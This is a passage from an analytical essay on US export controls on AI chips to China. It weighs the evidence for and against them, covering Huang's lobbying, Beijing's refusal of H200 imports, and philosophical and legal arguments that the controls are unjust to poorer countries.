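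The argument's weak point is that nobody may use the extra time. American companies compete with one another as well as with China, so OpenAI would still have a reason to release before Google even if every Chinese company were two years behind. The government may not slow them down either. In September 2026 Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The safety argument depends on the US using its lead to be more cautious.

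Belfield's proposal would give governments a way to require that caution. He calls the October 2022 controls "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime" for advanced AI chips and compares the chips to uranium. Enriching uranium takes scarce materials and large plants that inspectors can find, and training a frontier model takes a great many scarce chips in a data center that uses as much power as a town. Governments that control the supply could refuse chips to any developer, including an American one, that trained models in secret or without safety tests. Belfield would eventually write this into a treaty, and he values the present controls partly because they keep that option open.

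The controls do not yet work this way, because they select buyers mainly by nationality and location. A careful Chinese developer therefore faces restrictions that a careless American one does not. Belfield's plan assumes that progress will keep depending on very large clusters. He accepts that the case for it would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, removed that need.

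### Do the controls make the race worse?

The controls may also encourage the AI race that an American lead is supposed to make safer. Chinese leaders who expect to lose access to foreign chips have reason to spend more on their own and move faster. They also have reason to distrust any American proposal to slow down, because a pause would leave China in second place. Amodei hopes for a "unipolar world" in which the United States and its allies might take a "commanding and long-lasting lead". He says the aim is to prevent Chinese military dominance, not to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine, but the same chips serve military, scientific and medical uses.

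Belfield thinks an international AI agency that included China could reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. But he acknowledges that Chinese objections to the chip controls could prevent such an agency, as could general hostility between the two countries and American fears of espionage.

Supporters reply that the race would exist without the controls. Anthropic notes that China began its main programmes to develop a chip industry years before the controls. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast, that the Biden administration's approach was to "compete like hell" but to "intensively manage that competition so it didn't tip over into conflict". Anthropic also argues that talks on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead, because the lead gives it more influence.

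Events in 2026 support part of this reply. Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. In November, Bessent expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, even as BIS was about to publish its remote-access rule. The controls haven't prevented discussion. But a limit on how powerful a model either country may build would be much harder to agree on than an alert system, which requires very little of either side.

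The size of the lead matters here too. If it is small, the United States could face the hostility that the controls cause without gaining the time for caution that they are meant to provide. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months", close to the "few months" it used to describe a neck-and-neck race.

### What supporters predict

Supporters have made several predictions that later evidence can test.

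| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Huawei's output of computing power will fall from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027 (an analysis cited by Anthropic) | Huawei's share holds steady or rises |
| China can smuggle tens of thousands of chips but not millions (Amodei) | Investigators find diversion on the scale of millions |
| AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things will need millions of chips, and will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 (Amodei) | A developer builds it with far fewer chips |
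| China will soon drop or narrow its own limits on buying Nvidia chips, because its factories cannot meet demand (Institute for Progress, October 2025) | The limits last and Chinese developers still get enough compute |
| American models will be 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 if the United States tightens its controls and stops distillation, and only a few months ahead if it does not (Anthropic) | The gap stays small despite both measures, or grows large without them |

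The 2028 prediction will be the hardest to judge, because the United States both loosened and tightened its controls in 2026. Supporters could blame a small gap in 2028 on the H200 sales or credit the remote-access rule for a large one. The predictions about Huawei's output and the number of chips needed for very capable AI leave less room for such explanations.

The safety argument can also be tested. If it is right, a growing lead over China should prompt American developers to test their models for longer, or prompt the government to require it. China should also become more willing to accept limits on AI as it falls further behind. If the lead grows and neither happens, the controls may still serve American security, but supporters could no longer justify them as a way to buy time for caution.

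## The case that the controls defeat their own purpose

Some critics of the controls share the aims of keeping the United States ahead of China in AI and keeping advanced chips from China's military, but they think the controls work against both. They argue that Chinese companies find a way around every rule, that the rules send customers and money to Chinese chipmakers, and that selling to China would keep its developers dependent on American technology. These arguments sometimes conflict. For example, if Chinese companies could get all the Nvidia chips they wanted despite the rules, they would have little reason to buy Huawei's.

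Several of the critics have a financial interest in the question. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent months lobbying for sales to China that would earn his company billions. Daniel Castro works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a research institute that corporations help fund. Google, which designs its own AI chips, gives the Brookings Institution unrestricted donations. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of "boosting the profits of his company by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

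Huang had also insisted for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling, as Grunewald recounts in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). At the hearing he said he now believed that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Nvidia's assurances about where its chips go therefore need checking. Its argument about Chinese chipmakers should be judged separately, since researchers who don't sell chips also make it.

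### A way around every rule

Each time BIS set a limit, in 2022 and 2023, Nvidia designed a chip that fell just below it. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), by Gupta, Walker and Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, describes how companies can also get around the rules by getting more out of weaker chips. The Chinese company Tencent could power its Hunyuan-Large model with H20s, which then needed no licence. The paper argues that broader gains in efficiency have eroded the advantage the controls first gave the United States.

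It takes nearly seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100. If Chinese engineers find a method that needs half the arithmetic, between three and four H20s could do the work of one H100 running the old method. BIS can require a licence for the H20, as it did in April 2025, but the engineers could still use the method.

Chatham House argues more broadly that a policy aimed at hardware affects less and less of what makes AI capable, because developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms and cheaper ways of running them. It accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' compute, but points out that DeepSeek still released highly competitive models.

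Amodei's reply, that American developers soon adopt the same methods, is fair if the aim is to keep an American lead. It doesn't help if the aim is to deny China's military a particular ability, such as finding flaws in software, because each gain in efficiency lowers the number of chips that ability requires, whatever American companies do.

The argument also supports wider controls as much as weaker ones. Chatham House wants governments to add limits on large training runs, checks on who uses frontier models through the cloud, and restrictions on the queries people can run. Evading all of these would be much harder than evading one or two. Restrictions on queries would not work on open-weight models, though, because anyone who has downloaded one can run it without the developer's permission.

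### Customers for Huawei

Five years ago Chinese AI companies relied overwhelmingly on American technology. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, argues that the controls pushed them to invest in alternatives, because a company cannot build a billion-dollar business on chips that the next rule change may take away. Huawei gained the most. Growing demand helped it expand its research and production, its chips improved, and developers began to design products for them. Castro agrees that the controls delayed Chinese projects and forced companies to accept worse technology, but adds that "delays are not the same as strategic success".

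Nvidia lost Chinese customers to Huawei. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero (Fortune, 2025). The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, cites an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that export controls since 2010 have cost the affected American companies $158 billion in market value, nearly nine times the $18 billion that the targeted Chinese companies lost. The American companies' revenue also fell by an average of 8.9%, and critics conclude that these companies have less to spend on the research that keeps them ahead.

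The economists' figures go back well before the AI chip controls, and a fall in share prices is a cost of the policy rather than evidence that it failed. Nvidia's research also faces little danger at present. Huang expected to sell at least $1 trillion of the company's two newest generations of chips through 2027 and still fall short of demand, according to the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). As long as its suppliers have no spare capacity, Nvidia can replace most of its lost Chinese sales with sales to other customers. It would have more trouble replacing the Chinese engineers who now learn to use Huawei's products instead of its own.

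It is unclear how much of Huawei's growth the controls caused. Castro says that Huawei's executives acknowledge the role of American policy, but an example in Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) suggests that China might have protected its chipmakers anyway. In the early 2000s, China refused to let Visa and Mastercard handle domestic payments, although their networks were better than that of its own UnionPay. It lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, but Mastercard did not process a domestic payment in China until 2024. Brookings uses the example to explain why Beijing will sacrifice short-term quality to build up a domestic industry. The example also shows that Beijing can do so without being provoked by American export controls.

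The controls probably made more difference to private buyers. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent compete with Huawei in cloud computing and AI, so they would rather not rely on it for chips. Without the controls, Beijing would have had to push them to buy from Huawei while Nvidia offered better chips. The controls gave them a commercial reason to do so.

Buyers elsewhere could make the same choice. In June 2026 Brookings warned that extending the controls to third countries would isolate American companies from the world market. Five months later BIS extended them to four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil. If the warning is right, customers there will probably start ordering Chinese chips, provided China has any to spare.

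### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Most developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, its own software platform. To move from CUDA to Huawei, a company must rewrite and retest a good deal of code and have engineers who know the new platform. Each additional CUDA user also gives others more reason to write tools for it. Huang thinks the United States should want Chinese developers to keep relying on CUDA. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate that the world's AI should run on American technology and that America should get the best chips first and in the largest numbers. Under these principles, China could still buy older chips.

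In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Huang said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first. Patel objected that a model like DeepSeek's can run on any company's chips. Huang replied that DeepSeek might optimise it for Huawei's design, which would put American chips at a disadvantage. By June, according to Brookings, DeepSeek had optimised its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chip.

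The United States can use China's dependence as leverage only if it is willing to cut off supply, but doing so gives buyers more reason to find another supplier. The Internet Governance Project makes this point about "weaponized interdependence", a term that the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman popularised for the use of economic ties as a source of power. For example, after Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip and then relented, Chinese authorities told companies not to buy it, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it.

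Selling to China also leaves the United States with less computing power while chips are scarce. The H200 uses the same memory as the newer B200, and the Institute for Progress estimates that every 100,000 H200s Nvidia makes for China could delay about 75,000 B200s. Because the B200 is much faster, American customers would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. The estimate assumes that memory makers cannot increase supply at all, and it applies only to new production. The institute found only weak evidence that selling H200s already in stock would leave American buyers with fewer chips.

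### What happened to the H200

President Trump's December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales tested the dependence argument. The January rule capped the volume and required sellers to certify that exports would not leave American buyers short. The Institute for Progress calculated that the cap could allow between 787,000 and one million chips. A million would give Chinese developers about four times as much computing power as China's own factories could supply in 2026. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million by January.

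Beijing then held up the imports. Nvidia made about 250,000 new H200s before it reportedly paused production in early March to wait for Chinese approval. Washington cleared ten buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, but Brookings reports that none had bought any H200s by mid-May. Trump said this was "because they chose not to" and that China wanted to develop its own chips.

The Chinese government relented a little in the summer. In July officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia chips for training models but should favour Chinese chips for running them, according to a report in The Information cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, James reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach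 China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Each company's American licence apparently covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

By early November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more awaited shipment in Hong Kong. Grunewald estimated on 11 November that about 40,000 had entered mainland China since Trump's decision. That is 4–5% of what the American cap might have allowed.

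Six days later Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason. Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion worth of these chips in the quarter to 25 October. At the reported price of $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 H200s, so many of the chips sold may still have been in Hong Kong or in data centers abroad.

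### How to read Beijing's refusal

The episode is strong evidence that Washington could not keep China dependent simply by agreeing to sell it chips. Chinese companies wanted them. By late October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. But the Chinese government would not let companies import many.

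The terms Beijing offered in July also poorly served the goal of getting Chinese developers "addicted", as Lutnick had put it. They reserved American chips for training, where Chinese developers most needed them, and steered the work of running models to domestic suppliers. The Institute for Progress says running models may take up to two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026. Huawei could therefore keep most of the orders while Nvidia helped Chinese developers with the training that American officials most want to slow.

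Critics can still blame the controls for Beijing's decision. Brookings thinks Chinese officials learned from the H20 that Washington would keep changing the rules. It quotes the technology analyst Paul Triolo describing Nvidia's chips as part of a platform "that Washington has repeatedly demonstrated it is willing to restrict". AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026) reports that after Nvidia reinstated Huang in late November, the state-backed *Global Times* warned against expecting looser American rules and urged self-reliance. If distrust drove Beijing's decision, sales might have kept China dependent on American chips had the United States never restricted them. But that distrust also weakens Huang's case for selling now, and Brookings concludes that American companies have lost the Chinese market for good.

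Supporters of the controls can reply that Beijing would have built its own chips anyway, much as it built its own payment network. In that case, more H200 sales would have given China computing power without making it dependent for long. But a year after the Institute for Progress, which supports the controls, predicted that China would soon relax its limits on Nvidia chips, those limits had loosened only slightly. Supporters also cannot credit American controls with keeping out the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, since it was Beijing that withheld approval.

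China can refuse imports of American chips and still use American technology. Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips in other countries, which made it easier for Beijing to turn H200s away. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that the American rules allow. The total list price was over $35 billion. These orders are hard to reconcile with Brookings' statement in June that American companies had "exactly zero" share of China's AI chip market and no prospect of recovering it.

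Beijing's later decisions may show which explanation is better. If Beijing mainly wants to protect Huawei, it is likely to admit more American chips when Huawei cannot meet demand and fewer as Huawei's output grows. If it mainly distrusts Washington, it is likely to remain cautious about American chips even when Chinese companies badly need them.

### Whether it matters who is first

Some critics doubt that a lead in frontier AI is worth so much. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries compete for wealth and power mainly by putting new technologies to work across their economies, and that being the first to develop them matters less. The Internet Governance Project applies this argument to the chip controls and doubts that a lead of six or nine months would decide a conflict between the United States and China.

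According to Brookings, Chinese officials see AI in much the same way. Under their AI Plus policy, they promise to support companies that use AI in science, industry and consumer services. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and by some estimates its models cost about a sixth as much to use as the leading American ones. A model several months behind the best may be good enough for most of this work. If so, the controls protect a lead of little value and lose the United States foreign customers who would have spread its technology.

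But spreading AI through an economy also requires chips. Every answer a model gives requires computation, so a country short of chips can run fewer models in its factories and offices, however cheap its electricity. The price of H200 servers suggests that Chinese companies are short of chips. So even if Ding is right about what makes countries powerful, the controls could still hold China back by limiting how widely it uses AI.

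Brookings also argues that the strictest controls make sense only if superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks, is near. Its *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) cites an article by Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, who think much of chip policy depends on whether AI accelerates towards superintelligence or plateaus for a long time. If it accelerates, they would tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain. Brookings replied in February that AI progress seemed to have "hit a wall", and that this made looser controls reasonable.

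That judgement was wrong. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only two months later, and AI advanced rapidly during the rest of 2026. By Brookings' reasoning, such progress strengthens the case for strict controls. A model as good at finding security bugs as Mythos Preview is also valuable to an army or an intelligence agency well before anyone builds superintelligence.

The pace of AI progress also affects how much it matters if the controls strengthen Huawei. Huawei says that by 2031 its chips could match TSMC's 1.4-nanometre generation, which is more advanced than anything Nvidia sells today. If AI gives one country a decisive advantage before then, a stronger Huawei will have arrived too late to change the outcome. If the benefits come gradually over decades, the United States may gain a few years' lead but face a stronger competitor long afterwards. Timothy B. Lee, an analyst quoted by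 Brookings, made a similar point about the AI Diffusion Rule, which he said seemed "optimized for a world where transformative AI emerges within 3–5 years".

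## The case that the controls are unjust

The controls could be unfair even if they achieved everything their supporters hope for. Critics who think they are unfair make two complaints. The distributive complaint is about who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens. For example, a university in a poor country might go without computing power because of a rivalry between two richer countries. The procedural complaint is about how the rules are made. The United States wrote its rules without the agreement of most of the countries they affect, and those countries have almost nowhere to appeal.

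One complaint is about who gets chips and the other is about who decides, and a government could settle one without settling the other. If the United States approved every chip sale that poorer countries wanted but kept the power to cut them off at any time, those countries would have the chips but no say in the decision. If most of the world's governments voted to deny chips to a few unpopular countries, the procedure might be fair but the outcome unfair.

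In *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024) set out four tests for AI policy that cover both complaints: who gets the benefits, who bears the burdens, who has a voice in setting standards, and whether poorer countries gain the capacity to build their own AI. They argue that helping those countries is a duty under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights rather than charity. The United States signed the covenant but never ratified it, so the argument has more moral than legal force there.

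### Who could have a complaint

Of the groups that could call the controls unjust, the Chinese government is the most obvious but arguably has the weakest case, since its army and police are the main reason for the controls. Chinese civilians and researchers have a stronger case. An exporter needs a licence to send H100s to a hospital in Chengdu, just as it would for a weapons laboratory, though the hospital's doctors did not choose China's military policy and cannot vote against it. People in poorer countries that the United States does not regard as rivals may have the strongest case. A Malaysian company, for example, now needs a licence for chips that its American neighbours can buy without one.

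How much the hospital's complaint counts depends on whether countries owe justice to one another or to individual people. *International Distributive Justice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that John Rawls asked what "peoples" owe one another and considered individuals only indirectly. Beitz (1979), in *Political Theory and International Relations*, argues that individual people hold the basic claims of justice. If Beitz is right, a Chinese researcher's loss counts as much as an American's, whatever their governments have done to each other.

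American officials faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when India asked to buy a supercomputer. The Pentagon objected because India had a nuclear weapons programme and close ties to the Soviet Union, but the Commerce Department eventually licensed the sale of a mid-powered Cray. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* (2025) opens with this case and gives three arguments that today's controls can be unjust. The arguments come from the philosophers Aaron James, Laura Valentini and Charles Beitz, who wrote about the global economy years before the chip controls, so their strength here depends largely on how well they apply to chips.

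### Fair gains from trade

Countries trade because each expects to gain, and Aaron James argues that this gives them duties to share the gains fairly. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Fairness in Practice*, a review of James's book of the same name, sets out three principles:

1. Trade should leave no individual worse off than he or she would be in a closed society.
2. Trading nations should share the gains from trade equally, though a nation in great need may claim more.
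3. Each nation should share its own gains equally among its citizens, unless it has a special reason not to.

The second principle applies only to the gains from trade. Suppose a rich country would produce 100 by itself and a poor one 20, and trade raises these figures to 160 and 30. Trade adds 70, so an equal split would give each country 35, for totals of 135 and 55. The rich country would still be much richer, but the poor one would have 25 more than it does now.

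James uses the principle to criticise the World Trade Organization's patent rules. They look fair because they bind every country equally, but James argues that poor countries need free use of some patented ideas to get their share of the gains. According to the Cairo Review, the chip controls may unfairly disadvantage poorer countries in the same way, because these countries are already behind in the digital economy.

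The first principle gives little support to a country without chips, because a country that could not make an H100 on its own is no worse off than it would be in isolation when nobody will sell it one. The second is more useful to critics, since a control that lowers a poor country's gains from trade moves the world further from an equal split. But it applies to the structure of trade over time, so one refused licence is not enough to show injustice. A critic would have to show that the controls, together with the other rules of trade, leave a country with less than its share. A critic might not be able to show this for China if it already gains more from trade than an equal split would give it.

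The comparison with isolation is also difficult to make. Risse and Wollner (2013), in *Critical Fairness in Practice*, doubt that it can set the benchmark for dividing the gains. No country makes an advanced chip alone, so any estimate of what Taiwan or the United States would have produced in isolation is close to guesswork.

Another difficulty is that James derives the principles from the purpose of trade as countries now practise it, which he takes to be raising national income. The review objects that the participants may disagree about that purpose and that James gives no clear standard for choosing between their views. An American official could cite the national security exception, which has been in trade law since 1947, to argue that countries never agreed to trade at the expense of their safety, and James's method does not clearly rule out that reading.

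### Coercion that needs a reason

A state that forces people to do something owes them a justification. Many philosophers think this is why states have special duties of economic justice to their own citizens. Laura Valentini, in *Coercion and (Global) Justice* (2011), argues that they define coercion too narrowly and so overlook much of it across borders. Valentini describes three kinds:

| Kind of coercion | Definition | How it might apply to chips |
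|---|---|---|
| Narrow | One agent intentionally forces another to act, or not to act, by a command backed by a threat | BIS forbids TSMC to fill a Chinese order and can cut it off from American suppliers |
| Interactional | One agent foreseeably and avoidably limits another's freedom in a non-trivial way, compared with no intervention | Nvidia would sell to the hospital in Chengdu if BIS did not require a licence |
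| Systemic | A system of rules limits some people's freedom in the same way, compared with the absence of that system | A start-up in a poor country finds that several governments' rules and cautious suppliers together leave it without chips |

The second and third kinds require neither a threat nor an intention to harm. Valentini's example is farm subsidies, which American and European governments pay to help their own farmers. These governments can foresee that farmers in poor countries will have to sell at prices that are low relative to their costs. Likewise, BIS does not intend to hurt an honest company in Thailand, but it can foresee that a licence requirement will do so. Companies' caution can add to the burden. The Cairo Review notes that they tend to go further than export rules require.

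Coercive controls are not necessarily unjust. A state coerces a criminal by sending him to prison, and may be right to do so. Valentini even accepts that a democracy coerces a would-be dictator. The argument obliges the United States to justify the controls to people abroad by showing that the rules respect everyone's freedom. Distrust of a country's army may justify restricting a weapons laboratory there, but it is a poor reason to restrict the Thai company.

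The limit on freedom also has to be more than trivial. A month's wait for a licence may be trivial, especially if the buyer can rent chips in the meantime, but a refusal that lasts for years would be hard to dismiss. Even philosophers who agree that the world economy is coercive disagree about what duties this creates. *Sufficiency, Equality and the Consequences of Global Coercion* contrasts Nicole Hassoun, who argues for duties of humanitarian aid, with Valentini, who thinks the duties go beyond aid. A country with enough food and medicine but no AI chips would have a complaint only on Valentini's account.

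### Dependence on a shared resource

The Cairo Review's third argument is that computing power is becoming as necessary to an economy as energy or water, so countries should share it fairly. The Review attributes this idea to Beitz, but Beitz makes two arguments, and one applies to chips better than the other.

One argument is about natural resources. Nobody deserves the oil or gold under their feet, so Beitz thinks that each person has an equal initial claim to a share of the world's resources, even if countries never trade. Resources differ from talents, which are part of the people who have them. People find resources "out there", and whoever takes a scarce one leaves less for everyone else. This argument does not fit chips well, because thousands of engineers designed the H100 and the machines that make it, and without their work there would have been no chips to share.

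Beitz's other argument, from interdependence, suits chips much better. Rawls held that inequalities within a society are just only if they most benefit its worst-off members. He applied this rule, the difference principle, only within a society because he saw a society as a scheme of cooperation. Beitz replies that trade and investment have made the world economy such a scheme too, because they create benefits and burdens that would not exist if countries kept to themselves. He concludes that the rule should apply to everyone in the world, including people whose countries do not gain from the scheme.

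An advanced chip is the product of this kind of cooperation. Some of the work behind AI also comes from countries that have few chips. *The Janus-Face of Innovation* (Muğurtay, 2024) describes people in Africa and other poorer regions who label images and text for AI companies for low wages, then pay the same price as anyone else for the advanced versions of the products. The essay calls unequal access to AI a side effect of competition among companies and governments. The chip controls are an example of that competition, though the essay is not about them.

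Not everyone accepts that trade creates such duties. The philosopher Brian Barry, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, observed that people traded pottery and weapons in prehistoric times without becoming partners in a single enterprise. But Barry was describing trade "freely undertaken", so the objection is somewhat weaker if American law stops a Taiwanese seller and a foreign buyer from making a deal they both want.

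Beitz also explains how trade can give one country power over another. If a country would lose a lot by ending a relationship, a partner with less to lose can threaten to end it. The Cairo Review gives the example of Ukraine's dependence on the American satellite service Starlink, which Washington reportedly used as leverage in negotiations. The chip controls fit this account. China got the Affiliates Rule suspended in 2025 because American manufacturers needed its minerals. A country without such minerals has to rely on American goodwill, which is a fairness problem even if Washington treats that country generously.

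### A say for everyone affected

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. It is the modern form of a maxim of Roman law, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all." Under this principle, people in Brazil or Malaysia would have a claim to take part in decisions about chips even if they got as many as they wanted.

The difficulty with the all-affected principle is that almost everyone is affected by something. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) recounts that the political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought the principle was very likely the best general one available for inclusion, cited a friend in Latin America who said, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them. The theorist Robert Goodin accepts something close to this, arguing that everyone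 in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on any decision that might affect them. A large country could then make hardly any decision about technology, taxes or interest rates on its own.

Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, objects that being affected by a decision does not by itself give anyone a right to make it. Rejected suitors may care deeply about whom a person marries, but they get no vote. Valentini separates who should decide from how they should decide, and thinks that decision makers should often consider the people affected even when those people have no right to take part. *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* goes further and rejects all five possible reasons it examines for the principle, including self-government, the protection of people's interests and fairness.

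A narrower rule, the all-subjected principle, would give a say only to those whom a decision coerces or commands. It would exclude a student in Kenya who pays more for cloud computing because chips are scarce. But it could include the owner of a Malaysian data center, who must now apply to BIS before serving large Chinese customers. The owner must obey an American rule but has no vote for the officials who wrote it. This seems a stronger complaint than that of someone who is merely affected, and it applies to relatively few people.

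People can also have a say without having a vote. Fung and Gray mention a right to speak in public deliberations, and a duty on officials to review how a decision affects outsiders. BIS could, for example, have published its evidence on diversion in the five countries it named in November and heard their governments' replies before the licence requirement began. Buyers might have stockpiled chips during the delay, which is a reason to impose a temporary rule first and hold the hearing soon afterwards. BIS is taking comments until January, but this does not commit it to answering a foreign government's objections.

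### What international law allows

In Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026), Shivam Kumar, a law student at the University of Allahabad, turns these complaints into a legal argument, mainly against the AI Diffusion Rule and its three tiers of countries. Kumar objects that one state sorted all the others without their consent, with no duty to justify the distinctions and no forum where those states could challenge them. Kumar does not address whether the controls are good policy.

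Kumar relies on the sovereign equality of states, which Article 2(1) of the United Nations Charter recognises. Kumar also reads the 1986 UN Declaration on the Right to Development as supporting a country's right to choose its own economic future. If one government can ration the computing power a modern economy needs, Kumar argues, it can cancel that right by executive order.

Neither principle is enough to show that the controls are unjust. The Declaration is a General Assembly resolution and does not bind states as a treaty would. Sovereign equality gives states equal legal standing, but it does not oblige them to treat all their trading partners alike. The United States is also sovereign, and Kumar accepts that states have a recognised right to control what leaves their territory, with only modest limits. Sovereign equality is a stronger objection to the foreign direct product rule, because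 that rule covers goods that leave another state's territory. Kumar argues that no law obliges the main foreign companies to obey the rule.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) limits some export restrictions, but Article XXI exempts action that a government considers necessary to protect its essential security interests. The United States has held that each government may judge this for itself. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel partly disagreed in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*. According to Kumar, the panel held that the exception is not entirely "self-judging" and that judges can review its use, but it left governments a great deal of discretion.

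No panel has yet applied these rules to the AI chip controls. If one did, the United States could make a serious case for keeping chips from China's military. It would have more trouble defending its restrictions on the H200, because it is willing to license that chip for a share of the revenue, which weakens any claim that withholding it was essential to security.

Kumar's statement that an excluded country has "no international legal forum" is a little too strong, since a member of the World Trade Organization could bring a case there. But the case would be hard to win, and a victory might have little effect because the organisation's Appellate Body no longer functions. A country also has nowhere to argue the narrower point that officials have misjudged its risk of diversion.

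Oversight inside the United States doesn't fill this gap. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for two years and require Congress to approve individual chip licences. The act would be a real check on the president, but members of Congress answer only to American voters.

Part of Kumar's case is out of date because BIS has dropped most of the Diffusion Rule. The complaint still applies, to a lesser extent, because the November rule singles out five countries and lets American officials add more. The November rule at least has a stated reason, the risk of diversion, whereas Kumar found that the Diffusion Rule's tiers closely matched countries' alignment with the United States.

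### Does any country owe another its technology?

Defenders of the controls can reject the distributive complaint outright. American companies and taxpayers paid for much of the research behind AI chips. If Nvidia had never existed, no country could complain of being without its products, and it seems odd that inventing something should create a duty to sell it to everyone. Rawls supports this view in his later work, where he argues that well-off peoples should help those who cannot yet sustain decent institutions but have no duty to reduce inequality beyond that point. He also thought that a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and institutions. The Cairo Review partly agrees, arguing that access to AI is valuable mainly to countries with the institutions to use it well.

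This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the United States must supply the world with chips, but export controls also stop willing sellers, such as Nvidia, from trading with willing buyers. When the chips come from Taiwan, the United States is also withholding the product of other people's work. Owning some of a factory's tools may justify setting conditions on how the factory uses them, but it much less clearly justifies controlling everything they help to make.

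The reply also doesn't answer the procedural complaint. Rawls's own principles treat peoples as equals and as parties to the agreements that bind them. In his theory, inequality between peoples is unjust if it damages their relations as equals, for instance by leaving some too weak to negotiate. A country that fears losing its supply of chips may be in that position.

### Security as a reason to refuse

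A government's first duty is to protect its people, and no one has a fair claim to equipment that would help attack them. If AI can find flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power stations, a state may reasonably refuse to help a rival build more such AI, even if this does some harm to innocent buyers. Officials cannot track how every chip in China is used, and a civilian company there could pass its chips or models to the army. Defenders of the controls can therefore argue that a rule limited to military buyers would protect nobody.

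The Cairo Review objects to "balancing" justice against security, because claims of justice may be strict requirements rather than interests to trade off. Taken literally, this objection is too strong, since it could forbid refusing a sale even when the refusal would prevent an attack. The essay also accepts that governments cannot dismiss security concerns, and it asks them to restrict only "truly strategic technologies". To decide which technologies qualify, officials would still have to balance the danger of a sale against the harm of refusing it.

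A more workable test is whether the controls reduce a real danger and whether a narrower rule would do nearly as well. The controls do poorly on both parts. A ban on millions of chips could burden many civilians and still miss the few hundred that a military laboratory may need. A narrower rule also looks possible, since BIS already reviews H200 sales case by case. The wider aim of slowing all of China's frontier AI fits a broad ban better, but it is harder to justify to a Chinese doctor, because it treats her country's general progress as the threat. The Cairo Review asks governments to audit the policy for this reason. If the policy does not work, or mainly protects American companies, governments have no good justification to offer the people it burdens.

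### Does everyone gain from fewer chips?

Some supporters claim that the controls benefit the whole world, including people who cannot buy chips. The controls might reduce the number of developers able to build AI that helps terrorists or escapes human control, and a secure lead might let American companies work more carefully. People in China could also gain if the controls kept surveillance tools from their police. This reply uses the philosophical arguments' own standards, since Beitz's rule permits an inequality that most benefits the world's worst-off people, and Valentini permits coercion that respects everyone's freedom.

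The argument for the controls depends on facts that supporters have not yet established. If American companies do not use their lead to be more careful, the controls disadvantage people in poorer countries now without producing the caution meant to justify them. Kumar compares the tiers to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which developing countries criticised for fixing an existing hierarchy in law, though those countries could at least decide whether to sign it. If the controls benefit everyone, the United States should find it easier to ask other countries for their consent.

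### China's own restrictions

China's own conduct weakens its complaint about being denied American technology. It restricts exports too, and has used its minerals to win concessions on chips, so it can hardly object in principle when another government does the same. Beijing has also kept out most of the H200s that Washington was willing to sell.

The hospital in Chengdu did not restrict any minerals, yet it may now need permission from two governments to get the chips it wants. Retaliation is even harder to justify to Malaysia or Brazil, which had no part in China's decisions. If China's export limits justify American ones, they justify limits on exports to China and little else.

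### A fairer scheme would still sort countries

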